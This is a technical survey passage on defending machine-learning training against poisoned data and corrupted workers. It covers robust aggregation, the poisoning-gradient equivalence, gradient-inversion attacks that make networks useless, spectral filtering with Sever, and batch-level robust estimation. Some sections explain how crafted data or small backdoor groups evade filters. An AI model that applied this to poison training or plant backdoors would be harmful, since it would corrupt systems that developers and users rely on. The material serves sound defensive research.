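Peng and colleagues tested this with ten workers, one of which was poisoned. They trained softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. In one attack, the poisoned worker replaced each label b with 9 − b. In the other, it replaced each label with the class to which the current model gave the lowest probability. The second attack changes the labels during training, so it goes beyond the definition of a poisoned worker, whose dataset is fixed. But the worker still sends gradients computed on genuine features with false labels, so the bound for softmax regression covers this attack too.

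When all workers held similar data, most methods came close to the accuracy of training without an attack, but the plain average was visibly worse than the others for softmax regression. When each class went to a single worker, every method lost accuracy, but the plain average did best in both the convex and the non-convex tests. The trimmed mean failed altogether on the neural networks. The quantity A always stayed bounded, and ζ_max rose towards A as the workers' data differed more. With two or three poisoned workers in ten, the plain average still generally did best in the most heterogeneous setting.

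A larger set of runs varied both the heterogeneity and the share of false labels for the small network on MNIST. The researchers drew each worker's mixture of digits from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter makes the mixtures more uneven as it gets smaller. LFighter, the fourth defence, was designed for flipped labels. It groups the gradients into clusters and discards the smaller and denser one. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

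| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped at the poisoned worker | Plain average | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | 80% | 91.6 | 86.8 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 78.7 |
| 0.03 | All | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
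| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The last two rows show that the plain average stays ahead because it started ahead, not because it resists the attack better. As the share of flipped labels rises from none to all, the average loses 9.5 points, the trimmed mean 7.5 and LFighter 5.2. The trimmed mean was 14.5 points behind before anyone flipped a label, because it had been discarding honest data. These experiments are therefore better evidence that robust aggregation hurts performance than that averaging is safe.

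The table also shows that the average's advantage is fragile. When the poisoned worker flips all its labels, the average is the best method only at the most extreme heterogeneity, 0.01. It falls almost 11 points behind LFighter at 0.03 and about 11 points behind both LFighter and FABA at 0.1. Peng and colleagues recommend the average if the data are sufficiently heterogeneous or if the disturbance from false labels is comparable to the heterogeneity. An operator who cannot see the workers' data would have trouble checking either condition.

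### Networks without a server

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to workers who communicate only with their neighbours in a network. In each round, every worker takes a gradient step on its own model, sends the result to its neighbours and combines what it receives. The counterpart of the plain average is a weighted mean in which the weights each worker assigns add up to one, as do the weights assigned to it.

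A robust aggregator must now handle the corrupted share in each neighbourhood, which can be much larger than the overall share δ. Suppose one worker in a hundred is poisoned, but it is one of an honest worker's two neighbours. Counting the honest worker's own message, a third of the messages in that neighbourhood are poisoned. The robustness coefficient of the trimmed mean grows in proportion to δ_max/(1 − 2δ_max), where δ_max is the highest local share at any honest worker. In this example the ratio is 1, compared with about 0.01 if all workers reported to one server. For FABA the ratio is δ_max/(1 − 3δ_max), which is infinite in this example.

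The guarantee for robust aggregators also requires information to spread well among the honest workers alone. If the poisoned workers are the only link between two groups of honest ones, a rule that successfully ignores them cuts the network in two. With the weighted mean, poisoned workers still pass on what they receive, because they follow the protocol. Peng and colleagues prove that the error of the weighted mean does not depend on the shape of the network. With sufficiently heterogeneous data, it can beat robust aggregators in three situations:

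- The overall corrupted share is smaller than the highest local share.
- The honest workers do not form a connected network on their own.
- Their network is sparse and the highest local share is high.

In an experiment with ten workers, each worker held one class of MNIST digits, and one worker's labels were reversed. The weighted mean performed well on both networks tested. Five robust aggregators did much worse on one network than on the other, and there they fell behind the weighted mean. The main limitation of the extension, as of the original result, is that the disturbance must stay bounded and the workers must follow the protocol. Following the protocol matters more here because unpoisoned workers depend on poisoned ones to relay information.

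### When data can reproduce any message

The argument so far assumes that honest computation limits the adversary. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, found a setting in which it hardly does. In personalised federated learning, each user i trains a local model θ_i on their own data, and all users share a global model θ. The system minimises

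Σ_i [ℒ_i(θ_i) + R(θ, θ_i)],

where ℒ_i is the sum of the losses on user i's examples and R, the regulariser, pulls the local models and the global one together. A common choice is R = λ‖θ − θ_i‖². In each round, the server sends out θ, the users update their local models, and each of them reports the gradient of R with respect to θ. The server adds up these reports and takes a step.

In an example with three users and a single parameter, two honest users hold so much data that their local models stay at 2 and 3. Under the squared regulariser, the global model ends up at the average of the three local models, so an attacker who wants it to equal U needs a local model of 3U − 5. A Byzantine worker would have sent the same number in the earlier example with three gradients. Here the attacker can get the same effect without sending anything false, by supplying a large dataset consistent with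 that local model and letting the software compute the model from it.

The general theorem assumes that every user's loss is convex, that the server uses a constant step size, and that the system has a property called local PAC* learning. Under these assumptions, data poisoning can reach the same targets as converging gradient attacks, in which the attacker's messages settle to a fixed vector. If such an attack can bring the global model to some target, then a dataset exists that brings it as close to that target as the attacker likes, and the converse also holds.

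PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the asterisk means that the definition ignores computing time. Each honest user has a preferred model and uses it to label examples, perhaps with some noise. Learning is locally PAC* if every honest user, by supplying enough examples, can get a local model as close as desired to the preferred one, with probability as close to 1 as desired. This must hold whatever data the other users supply, though the number of examples needed may depend on those data. Without this property, an honest user might keep contributing data and never get a suitable model.

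Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression have this property. They show that the data's pull towards the preferred model grows in proportion to the number of examples the user adds. The regulariser's pull does not grow, so the data's pull eventually outweighs it.

The proof of the equivalence has two steps:

1. *From messages to a local model.* Suppose the attacker's messages settle at a vector g while the global model settles at the target. For the regularisers the theorem covers, some fixed local model produces a report of g at the target, or one as close to g as desired. Because the losses are convex, a point at which all the reports balance is a minimum. Training therefore ends at or near the target if the attacker simply keeps this local model in every round.
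2. *From a local model to a dataset.* The attacker labels examples as an honest user would who preferred that local model. With enough of them, local PAC* learning ensures that the system learns it almost exactly. A continuity argument then shows that the global model also ends up close to where it would have been.

The second step uses a guarantee designed for honest users. The system cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest user with unusual preferences, so whatever ensures that it learns from such users also ensures that it learns from attackers. Farhadkhani and colleagues also see an ethical difficulty in removing outliers. In content moderation, for example, honest users disagree about which words are abusive, so a system that removes outliers may remove a minority's views.

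The equivalence also extends impossibility results to poisoned data. When f of n users are corrupt, even if f is less than n/2, no method can guarantee that the distance between the global model and the average of the honest users' preferred models is less than f/(n − f) times the largest distance between any two of those preferred models. With 10 corrupt users in 100, this bound is 11% of the largest distance.

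### How much damage, and how a different regulariser limits it

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST with ten honest users, each holding 6,000 images, and one attacker who wanted the model to mislabel every digit. Under the squared regulariser, false gradients gave the attacker full control of the global model. False data also gave the attacker full control, with only 2,000 examples against the honest users' 60,000. The researchers also report a successful attack on the last layer of a deep network trained on CIFAR-10.

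They then replaced λ‖θ − θ_i‖² with the plain distance, λ‖θ − θ_i‖, and the gradient attack failed. The gradient of the squared distance grows with the distance, so a user with an extreme local model has a large effect on the global one. With the plain distance, the gradient never exceeds λ. In the three-user example, the global model becomes the median of the three local models, which again stays between 2 and 3. With many parameters, it becomes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the local models.

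The amount and kind of data matter too. The 2,000 examples were not restricted to valid pixel values. A version of the attack with that restriction worked equally well but needed many more examples. In linear regression a single example can be enough, but its features have to grow in proportion to the number of users and its label with the square of that number. A simple check for outliers could catch such an example. With features of ordinary size, the number of examples has to grow with the square of the number of users. The theorem does not limit how much data the attacker may supply, so it need not hold for a poisoned worker with exactly m examples.

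Boudou and colleagues object that the equivalence covers only distributed training without a robust aggregator. Equal harm under plain averaging, which protects against neither kind of attack, does not imply equal harm under a trimmed mean. They are right about rules that the server applies to the workers' messages. But the theorem also covers the plain-distance regulariser, which works much like a robust aggregator. The two kinds of attack can therefore be equivalent even in a system with some protection, where neither can do as much harm.

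The theorem also does not cover an attacker whose messages never converge. The matching dataset depends on the other workers' data, so the attacker has to know that data or infer it from how the global model changes. Peng's result does not conflict with the equivalence, because the attacker here chooses the features as well as the labels and can use any number of examples. Peng's bound on A fails once the features can be arbitrarily large.

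### Imitating gradients in neural networks

The equivalence does not extend to deep networks as a whole. If two neurons swap places along with their connections, the parameters change but the network computes the same function, so a user has no unique preferred model for the system to recover. The theory still applies to the last layer if that layer performs linear regression or classification and the others are fixed. But the attacker then has to find inputs that produce the right internal representation.

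Images also give an attacker less freedom than gradients. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while a gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, usually far more, so most vectors are probably not the gradient of any image. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested how much this protects a network in practice by searching for images whose gradients came as close as possible to the malicious gradients of known attacks.

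Both kinds of attacker had the same access, to make the comparison fair. The attacker saw the current parameters, knew the training method and had a separate sample of similar data, but did not see the honest examples in the current round. It controlled a share ε of each round's contributions and could create new ones every round. Its goal was to reduce the network's accuracy to that of random guessing, which is 10% with ten classes.

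With ordinary stochastic gradient descent and plain averaging, malicious gradients achieved this at ε = 1%. One kind of malicious image, also at 1%, made training diverge in three of four runs. Images that imitated two other gradient attacks slowed training only slightly or not at all. At ε = 5%, malicious images also drastically reduced accuracy under Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several messages, even though it was set to tolerate 10% corruption. Bouaziz and colleagues describe their attack as the first to make a neural network useless through poisoned data.

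Other settings gave more protection. Adam, a widely used training method, rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients. With Adam, 1% malicious gradients still reduced a network to guessing, but 20% malicious images lowered its best accuracy only from 67% to between 61% and 63%, though the network took 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach it instead of 4. A small vision transformer, a more recent type of network, was also vulnerable, but the attacks succeeded far less often and needed a larger share of malicious images. The attacks also became weaker when every malicious image had to resemble a real one.

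Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that poisoned data can do the same range of damage as malicious gradients but succeeds less often. But their attacker is stronger than a poisoned worker, who has to choose a dataset before training and keep it. In the earlier work they review, attackers who created their data only once slightly reduced the accuracy of neural networks but did not make any network useless.

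## The case for counting corrupted examples instead of corrupted workers

Many developers copy emails, reviews or web pages from thousands of sources into a single dataset and shuffle it before training, so the bad examples no longer belong to any particular worker. If a developer splits this data among workers to save time, even a small share of bad examples reaches almost every worker, so guarantees that rely on a majority of clean workers no longer apply.

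In this setting it makes more sense to count examples than workers. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) considers two cases: biological datasets with systematic labelling or measurement errors, and attackers who create fake user accounts to insert data into a training set. Pooling the data also helps the defender, because a developer who holds all of it can compute every gradient in-house and doesn't have to trust anyone's messages. In the notation for workers, there is one honest machine (n = 1) with m examples, and the adversary has chosen εm of them.

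### Gradient descent as repeated mean estimation

Let Q(θ) be the expected loss on a clean example. Its gradient ∇Q(θ) is the mean of the gradients of individual clean examples at θ. Ordinary training estimates this mean with a plain average, which a single bad example can move anywhere. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) instead estimates it in every round with a method that withstands a share ε of outliers, then takes the usual step. Earlier statisticians had mostly changed the loss function so that badly fitting examples counted for less, but the versions with the strongest guarantees took too long to compute. The first robust estimators that were both accurate and fast in high dimensions appeared in 2016, according to *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (Li, Diakonikolas and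 colleagues, 2024).

In high dimensions, a gradient's distance from the mean is a poor guide to whether it is bad. Suppose the model has d parameters and the honest gradients have variance σ² in every direction. (In the results on Byzantine workers, σ² bounded the total variance over all directions, which here is dσ².) A typical honest gradient then lies about σ√d from the mean, so a bad gradient at that distance does not look unusual. Honest gradients deviate from the mean in all directions, but if a fraction ε of the gradients are bad, the adversary can shift the average by about εσ√d by making them all deviate in the same direction. With 10,000 parameters and 1% bad examples, the shift is as large as σ. Discarding the gradients furthest from the mean does not prevent this. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean has a similar weakness, because its guarantee depends on the total spread and therefore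 permits an error that also grows with √d.

### The spectral filter

The bad gradients in this example differ from the honest ones in sharing a direction. They lie 100σ from the honest mean along it, so the variance in that direction is about 100σ² instead of σ². The spectral filter uses this to find them. In the version by Diakonikolas and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g_i of every remaining example at θ, and subtract the average gradient ḡ from each.
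2. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has them as its rows.
3. Give each example the score τ_i = ((g_i − ḡ) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
4. If the average score is at most 12σ², stop. (The published pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of σ, but the proof uses the average and σ².)
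5. Otherwise, draw a threshold at random between 0 and the highest score, remove every example whose score reaches it, and start again.

In the example, the bad gradients have pulled the average a distance σ away from the honest mean. The bad gradients' scores are about (99σ)², or 9,800σ², while the honest scores average 2σ². If no honest gradient has a higher score than the bad ones, the first pass removes all the bad examples and about one honest example in 5,000.

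A cleverer adversary would spread its examples out so that some get low scores. The random threshold counters this by making an example's chance of removal proportional to its score. A group of examples therefore loses members, on average, in proportion to its total score, and Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the bad examples have at least half the total whenever the filter does not stop. If the overall average lies within 2σ of the honest average along v, the honest scores average at most 6σ², which is half the 12σ² that triggers a removal. If it lies further away, the bad examples must have moved it there, and because they are few, they must lie much further out than the honest ones.

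Each pass thus removes, on average, at least as many bad examples as good ones, so with probability at least 90%, the filter never removes more than 11εm examples. With 1% contamination, that limit is 11% of the data.

### Why the remaining error is of order σ√ε

Some bad examples may survive the filter. Suppose they make up a share ε of what is left and lie, on average, a distance D from the overall average in some direction. They then contribute at least εD² to the variance in that direction. Since the filter stopped, no direction has a variance above 12σ², so D is at most σ√(12/ε). The survivors shift the average by about εD, which is at most

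ε · σ√(12/ε) = σ√(12ε).

If 1% of the examples are bad, they can lie up to 35σ away and shift the average by up to 0.35σ. If 4% are bad, they can lie only 17σ away, but there are four times as many, so they can shift the average by up to 0.69σ, about twice as far.

The same calculation covers honest examples that the adversary deleted or the filter removed by mistake. They also make up a share of order ε, and their variance is at most of order σ², so losing them moves the average by at most order σ√ε. The final estimate is therefore within order σ√ε of the true gradient. The number of parameters, d, doesn't affect this bound, only the amount of data needed, which Li and colleagues put at about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors.

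More data will not reduce the error further, because the fraction of corrupted examples stays the same. An error of smaller order is also impossible if we assume only bounded variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the known methods with a smaller error either assume a specific distribution, such as a Gaussian, or need far more computation.

Errors do much less harm when they have no common direction. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) compared the gradients of single examples at the start of training, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average similarity was +0.52 for clean gradients and about 0 for corrupted ones. Such random errors mostly cancel in a large batch. An adversary has to coordinate its examples to do serious damage, and the filter tests for that coordination.

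### From the gradient to the trained model

Suppose Q is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex, and the estimated gradient is always within e of ∇Q. With step size 2/(μ + L), an exact gradient step multiplies the distance to the optimum θ* by at most (L − μ)/(L + μ). The error in the gradient adds at most 2e/(L + μ). The distance therefore shrinks quickly at first and levels off at e/μ or less.

Since e is of order σ√ε, training ends within a distance of order σ√ε/μ from the optimum. The true gradient there can be kept to order σ√ε, so by the PL inequality the excess loss is of order εσ²/μ. For the loss ½(θ − x)² with e = 0.35σ, the final parameter is within 0.35σ of the optimum and the excess loss is at most 0.06σ².

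In practice the spread of the gradients depends on θ. In linear regression, an example's gradient is proportional to the model's error on that example, so a bad model produces widely scattered gradients. Prasad and colleagues therefore let the gradient error be as large as α‖θ − θ*‖ + β. Gradient descent still converges to within β/(μ − α) of θ* if α is below μ. Because α grows with √ε, this condition limits ε. For linear regression with unlimited data, ε must stay below a constant times μ²/(L² log d), so the method tolerates a hundredth as much contamination when L/μ = 10 as when L/μ = 1. In simulations by Prasad and colleagues, the parameters never left their starting point when ε was too high.

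The factor log d appears because Prasad and colleagues used an estimator other than the spectral filter. Their estimator splits the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half, takes the plain average in the low-variance half, and repeats the procedure on the high-variance half. They assumed Huber contamination and bounded fourth moments of the gradients. In simulated regressions with 10% outliers, their error stayed roughly constant as the number of parameters grew, while the errors of five alternatives increased. They also reconstructed photographs of faces partly covered with random blocks. Their average error per pixel was 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the best competing method and 0.05 for the best reconstruction possible with the same building blocks.

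If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, a small gradient is a weaker guide to the distance to the optimum. The excess loss is then of order rσ√ε, where r is the radius of the region containing the permitted parameters. For logistic regression and the support vector machine, Diakonikolas and colleagues obtain an excess loss of order ε^{1/4}, up to logarithmic factors. At 1% contamination, ε^{1/4} is 0.32, while √ε is 0.1. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) also derives robust regression from bounded gradient variance, but warns that the result is not necessarily optimal.

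For nonconvex losses, a small estimated gradient still implies a small true gradient. Training can reach an approximate stationary point where ‖∇Q‖ is of order σ√ε, so the floor on ‖∇Q‖² is of order εσ². This floor remains even if all clean data come from one distribution, unlike the floor of order δζ² for corrupted workers.

A stationary point can be a saddle point rather than a minimum, with zero gradient but a direction in which the loss falls. Li and colleagues exclude clear saddle points by applying robust mean estimation to the second derivatives as well. At the point they reach, the gradient is of order σ√ε, and the downward curvature in any direction is at most of a similar order, with σ replaced by the spread of the second derivatives. But a model with d parameters has d² second derivatives, so the method needs about d²/ε examples, which is ten billion for 10,000 parameters and 1%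 contamination. For one problem, they also give evidence that no efficient algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer examples.

That problem is low-rank matrix sensing, the task of recovering a matrix from weighted sums of its entries. The adversary may corrupt both the weights and the sums. If the clean measurements contain no noise and ε is small enough, the method recovers the matrix exactly, with no error floor. Every clean example has a zero gradient at the correct answer, so the clean examples' gradients become more alike as training approaches it. The filter then estimates their mean more accurately, and the next step gets closer still. The error floor therefore depends on how much these gradients vary near the end of training, not at the start.

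### Sever: filter after training

Filtering at every step takes a lot of computation. A stochastic gradient step normally uses a small batch, say 100 examples, but the filter has to go through the whole dataset. With a million examples, each step would need 10,000 times as many gradients. Diakonikolas and colleagues also found that few of these passes removed any examples.

Sever trains the model in the ordinary way and runs the filter only at the end. If the filter removes examples, Sever trains again on the rest. If it removes none, the average of the remaining gradients is close to the true gradient. Training has already brought that average close to zero, so the true gradient must be small. With probability at least 90%, the final model is an approximate stationary point with ‖∇Q‖ of order σ√ε, plus whatever inaccuracy the ordinary training leaves. The proof requires a single set of good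 examples whose gradients have bounded variance at every θ, whereas the slower method allows the good set to change with θ.

The experiments used a simplified filter that removed a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each of a fixed number of rounds. They compared Sever with defences that remove examples with unusual features, large losses or large gradients, and with one that fits models to many random subsets of the data.

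One task was to predict the activity of drug candidates from 410 features. The outliers were designed to push the regression towards predicting zero for everything. The mean squared error was 1.23 without outliers. With 10% outliers, it was 1.42 for Sever and between 1.51 and 2.33 for the other defences. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence because they mainly discarded good data, which increased the share of outliers.

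The other task was to recognise spam in emails from the energy company Enron. With 1% outliers, Sever misclassified at most 7.3% of the test emails under any of the attacks tried. The other defences reached between 13.4% and 20.5%, and training on clean data gave 3%. With 3% outliers, Sever's error stayed below 7% in 42 of 48 attacks but rose as high as 13.5% in the other six. In those six, the model had learned to classify some of the outliers as the adversary had labelled them, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not find them. After the filter removed the other outliers, the model stopped giving these the adversary's labels, and their scores rose. A third round of filtering brought the error down to at most 7.4% in all six.

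These results go beyond what the theory covers. The theory requires d/ε examples, which is about half a million for the spam model's 5,116 features at 1% contamination, but the model had only 4,137 training emails. Sever's theorem applies to neural networks if its assumptions hold, but the experiments tested only simple models, namely linear regression and support vector machines. The attacks added examples but never deleted any.

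### The cost of individual gradients

The filter needs the gradient of each example, while ordinary training software needs only the average gradient of a batch. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes up 4 gigabytes at the usual 4 bytes per number, so 1,000 of them take up 4 terabytes.

The developer can find the direction v without storing all the gradients at once, by going through the examples repeatedly and adding up their gradients one at a time, with weights that depend on the current guess for v. Li and colleagues note that the fastest robust estimators need only a logarithmic number of passes over the data. Sever adds only a few extra training runs, but these add a lot of time when a single run takes months. Fine-tuning, in which developers adapt an existing model with a much smaller dataset, is a more realistic use. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026)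 cites one such method, GradSentry, which filters out suspicious examples during language-model fine-tuning using a spectral measure of their gradients.

An alternative that takes less computation is to shorten each example's gradient to a set length if it exceeds that length, before averaging. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) reports that this outperformed both ordinary training and the usual clipping of only the batch average, even after counting the extra computation. In a test with GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, clipping the average of each small batch before combining the batches was enough.

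That work deals with naturally erratic gradients, however, and clipping offers less protection against an adversary. If the maximum length is C, coordinated bad examples can still shift the average by about εC. Making C much smaller than a typical honest gradient would distort the honest gradients too, and their typical length can be as large as σ√d. The shift can therefore grow with dimension, which the filter avoids. Clipping whole batches also makes the batch, rather than the example, the unit of corruption, and with 1% bad examples, 63% of batches of 100 contain at least one.

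### When honest gradients vary too much

The σ√ε bound is useful only if σ is moderate. *ROOT* (2025), which proposes a training method for large language models, notes that gradients in such training often contain abnormally large components. If a few uncorrupted examples produce enormous gradients, σ is enormous too, and the bound allows almost any error. If the developer sets σ too low, the filter keeps removing unusual but uncorrupted examples, much as a robust aggregator may discard an honest worker with rare data.

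The bound does not have to hold for every honest example. The proofs for linear regression treat the most extreme honest examples as outliers, which works as long as they are rare but does not help when the variation is widespread. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that real data often vary strongly in a few directions and little in the others. A single σ then has to be large enough for the strong directions, which gives the adversary the same large tolerance in the weak ones. They suggest using a filter that adapts to this pattern, or learning features on data known to be clean, but their theorem does not cover either approach.

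### Small groups and backdoors

Like the bounds for Byzantine workers, the σ√ε bound limits only the average error, so it does not rule out targeted attacks. A backdoor, for example, makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase.

The filter is also weak against small groups. Surviving examples can lie up to σ√(12/ε) from the average, so a smaller group can lie farther away. A group that makes up 0.01% of the data can lie almost 350σ away without triggering a removal, and some backdoors need very few examples. Sever also examines gradients only after training. By then the model may have learned the backdoor, and the backdoor examples produce almost no gradient, like the outliers in the spam experiment. The filter found those outliers after removing others, but backdoor examples may not depend on any others.

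Filtering during training would catch some of these examples before the model has learned them, but it would take much more computation. Even then, the theorem would guarantee only that the average error is small. Counting examples instead of workers therefore solves the problem of pooled data for attacks that aim to make the whole model worse, but a developer worried about a backdoor needs a different kind of test.

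## What the same corrupted fraction costs in each model

Bounds for corrupted workers depend on δ, the fraction of workers that are corrupted, and bounds for contaminated examples depend on ε, the fraction of examples that are contaminated. If both are 10% and every worker holds the same amount of data, the two models have the same number of bad examples, but the damage can still differ by a factor of 20 or more. The damage depends on whether the defender knows which examples came from the same source and on how much the honest sources differ from one another.

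### Learning from corrupted batches

The difference is easiest to see in a simpler problem than training a model. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, imagine a company that wants to estimate the probability of each of K words that people might type after a given phrase. Each of n phones supplies a batch of m examples. An adversary controls a fraction δ of the phones and may choose what they send after seeing all the honest batches. Unlike the server in distributed training, the company sees the examples themselves. A common measure of its error is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the true and the estimated probability of any set of words.

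If the adversary can instead corrupt a fraction ε of the individual examples, the error is at least of order ε, however much data the company collects. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a short proof, which works as follows for two words and ε = 10%. Either people never type the second word and the adversary has inserted it into a tenth of the examples, or people type it 10% of the time and the adversary has changed nothing. The company sees the same data in both cases, so its estimate must be off by at least 5 percentage points in one of them.

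This trick fails if the adversary has to corrupt whole batches. Suppose each batch has 400 examples and the adversary controls a tenth of the batches. The second word appears in none of the honest batches if people never type it, and about 40 times in each if they type it 10% of the time. Because the adversary cannot change the honest nine-tenths of the batches, it cannot make one case look like the other.

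The adversary can hide only a difference small enough that whole batches look alike. Qiao and Valiant's lower bound uses two candidate probabilities for the second word, (1 − δ/√(2m))/2 and (1 + δ/√(2m))/2, which here are 49.8% and 50.2%. The average count per batch differs by only 1.4, while honest counts vary by about 10 through chance. In each case, the adversary fills its batches with counts that are more common in the other case, so that the overall mixture of batches is the same in both. The error is then at least δ/(2√(2m)), or about 0.0018, compared with 0.05 for single examples.

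More generally, if two distributions differ by γ, the distributions over batches of m examples differ by at least order γ√m, until that reaches 1. An adversary who controls a fraction δ of the batches can hide a difference of order δ between batch distributions, so the adversary can hide a γ of at most order δ/√m. Qiao and Valiant proved that some method achieves this error when δ is below 1/900 and there are enough batches.

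### How to find a bad batch

Comparing batches word by word does not work when K is large. If there are far more words than examples in a batch, even an honest batch misses most of the words, and its frequencies look nothing like the true ones. Jain and Orlitsky therefore look at one set S of words at a time. The share of a batch that falls in S is an average of m yes-or-no outcomes, so in most honest batches it lies within a few multiples of 1/√m of the true value. Bad batches that stay in this range can shift the overall average by only about δ/√m, and those outside it stand out. For a given S, the method works as follows:

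1. Compute the share of each batch that falls in S, and take the median over all batches.
2. Give a batch the score 0 if its share lies within 3√(ln(6e/δ)/m) of the median, and otherwise the squared distance from the median.
3. While the total score is too high, delete batches at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores.

Each batch deleted this way is bad with probability at least 95%. The remaining difficulty is that there are 2^K possible sets. Qiao and Valiant's algorithms take time exponential in K or in m, while Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm uses semidefinite programming to find suspicious sets in polynomial time. Its error is of order δ√(log(1/δ)/m), and their theorem covers corrupted fractions of up to 40%.

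Fast algorithms may be unable to avoid the extra logarithm. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same order of error with a different polynomial-time method. It also proves that a broad class of efficient algorithms that access the data only through approximate averages cannot improve on that error in general.

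Jain and Orlitsky's theorem has poor constants. With 10% of batches corrupted and 400 examples per batch, it allows a total variation error of 0.38. The company could do better with no defence, since replacing 10% of the examples changes the observed frequencies by at most 0.1. In simulations, however, the method did nearly as well as an estimator that knew which batches were bad, even with 49% corruption. The theorem is therefore more useful for predicting how the error scales with δ and m than for estimating the error in a particular system.

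It also needs on the order of K/(δ² log(1/δ)) batches, or about 43,000 before constant factors for 1,000 words and 10% corruption. With fewer batches, the ordinary sampling error of order √(K/(nm)) dominates.

Honest phone users also differ from one another. If each honest batch may come from a distribution up to a distance s from the target, s adds to the error in full, however small δ is. Qiao and Valiant show that no method can avoid this, because all honest users might deviate from the target in the same direction. In distributed training, the target is the average loss of the honest workers, so their deviations cancel by definition. Differences among these workers then matter only to the extent an adversary can exploit them.

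### A hundred workers with 400 examples each

Each round of training estimates a mean, so a single mean is enough to compare the two kinds of corruption. Suppose 100 workers hold 400 numbers each, with standard deviation σ = 1 within each worker. The adversary corrupts 10% of the data, either by taking over ten workers or by replacing 40 numbers at every worker. Only the variance of the honest data is known. The figures below ignore constant factors.

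If the workers draw from the same distribution, contaminated examples cost σ√ε, or 0.32. This is the error that remains after robust estimation such as the spectral filter. Corrupted workers cost much less because the server can compare averages. An average of 400 honest examples has a standard deviation of only σ/√m = 0.05, and this takes the place of σ in the formula. The cost is √0.1 · 0.05, or 0.016, which is smaller by a factor of √m = 20. Without any adversary, the random error of the overall mean would be 0.005. (The advantage requires the same ten workers to stay corrupted while the others average their examples.)

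When the workers' own means differ, with heterogeneity ζ, the variance of the honest workers' averages rises to ζ² + σ²/m. Corrupted workers then add an error of √(δ(ζ² + σ²/m)).

| Heterogeneity ζ | Ten corrupted workers | 40 contaminated examples at every worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.096 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

At ζ = 1, knowing which examples belong together no longer helps. More examples per worker would not restore the advantage, because averaging reduces σ²/m but leaves ζ² unchanged. Even ζ = 0.05, a twentieth of the noise within a worker, doubles the variance of the averages. The contaminated examples do the same damage in every row because each worker can compare its examples with others from the same source.

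### One bad example at every worker

If the adversary replaces one example at each of the 100 workers, it corrupts only 0.25% of the data but changes every worker's average. If the honest examples average 0 and each bad one is 4,000, every worker reports a value near 10. Because the workers' messages agree closely, their median and trimmed mean are also about 10. Every worker counts as corrupted, so f = n, as in the earlier case of this kind, and no guarantee for corrupted workers applies.

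The workers can solve this problem by filtering their examples before averaging them, which leaves an error of order √0.0025 · σ = 0.05. If the adversary had put all 100 bad examples at a single worker, the server could have dealt with them without local filtering. With identical distributions, one corrupted worker in a hundred causes an error of √0.01 · 0.05, or 0.005. Spreading the bad examples across workers therefore makes them about ten times as harmful with local filtering, and the harm is unbounded without it.

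Local filtering depends on the workers running the filter. A Byzantine worker can skip it and send anything to the server, so the server also needs a robust aggregator.

### Filtering at both levels

Farhadkhani and colleagues analysed this combination in their 2024 paper. The adversary chooses all the data at f workers and a fraction ε of the examples at each of the others. In each round:

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters.
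2. Each honest worker computes the gradient of every one of its m examples and takes their coordinate-wise trimmed mean, dropping εm values at each end.
3. The server takes the trimmed mean of the n results, dropping f values at each end.
4. The server takes a step of size 1/L against the result.

The workers use their whole datasets in every round, so the method needs no momentum to suppress sampling noise. For PL losses, the excess loss after T rounds is at most

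exp(−μT/L) · Q0 + (κ_ε σ² + 3κκ_ε σ² + 3κζ²)/μ.

Here κ is the trimmed mean's coefficient from the result on Byzantine workers, and κ_ε is the same expression with ε in place of δ. The middle term in the brackets arises because local filtering leaves a different error at each worker, which spreads the honest messages further apart. It is of order δεσ², so it never exceeds the order of the other terms. As long as δ and ε stay clearly below one half, the error floor is of order

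(δζ² + εσ²)/μ.

The bound also holds if the f corrupted workers are Byzantine.

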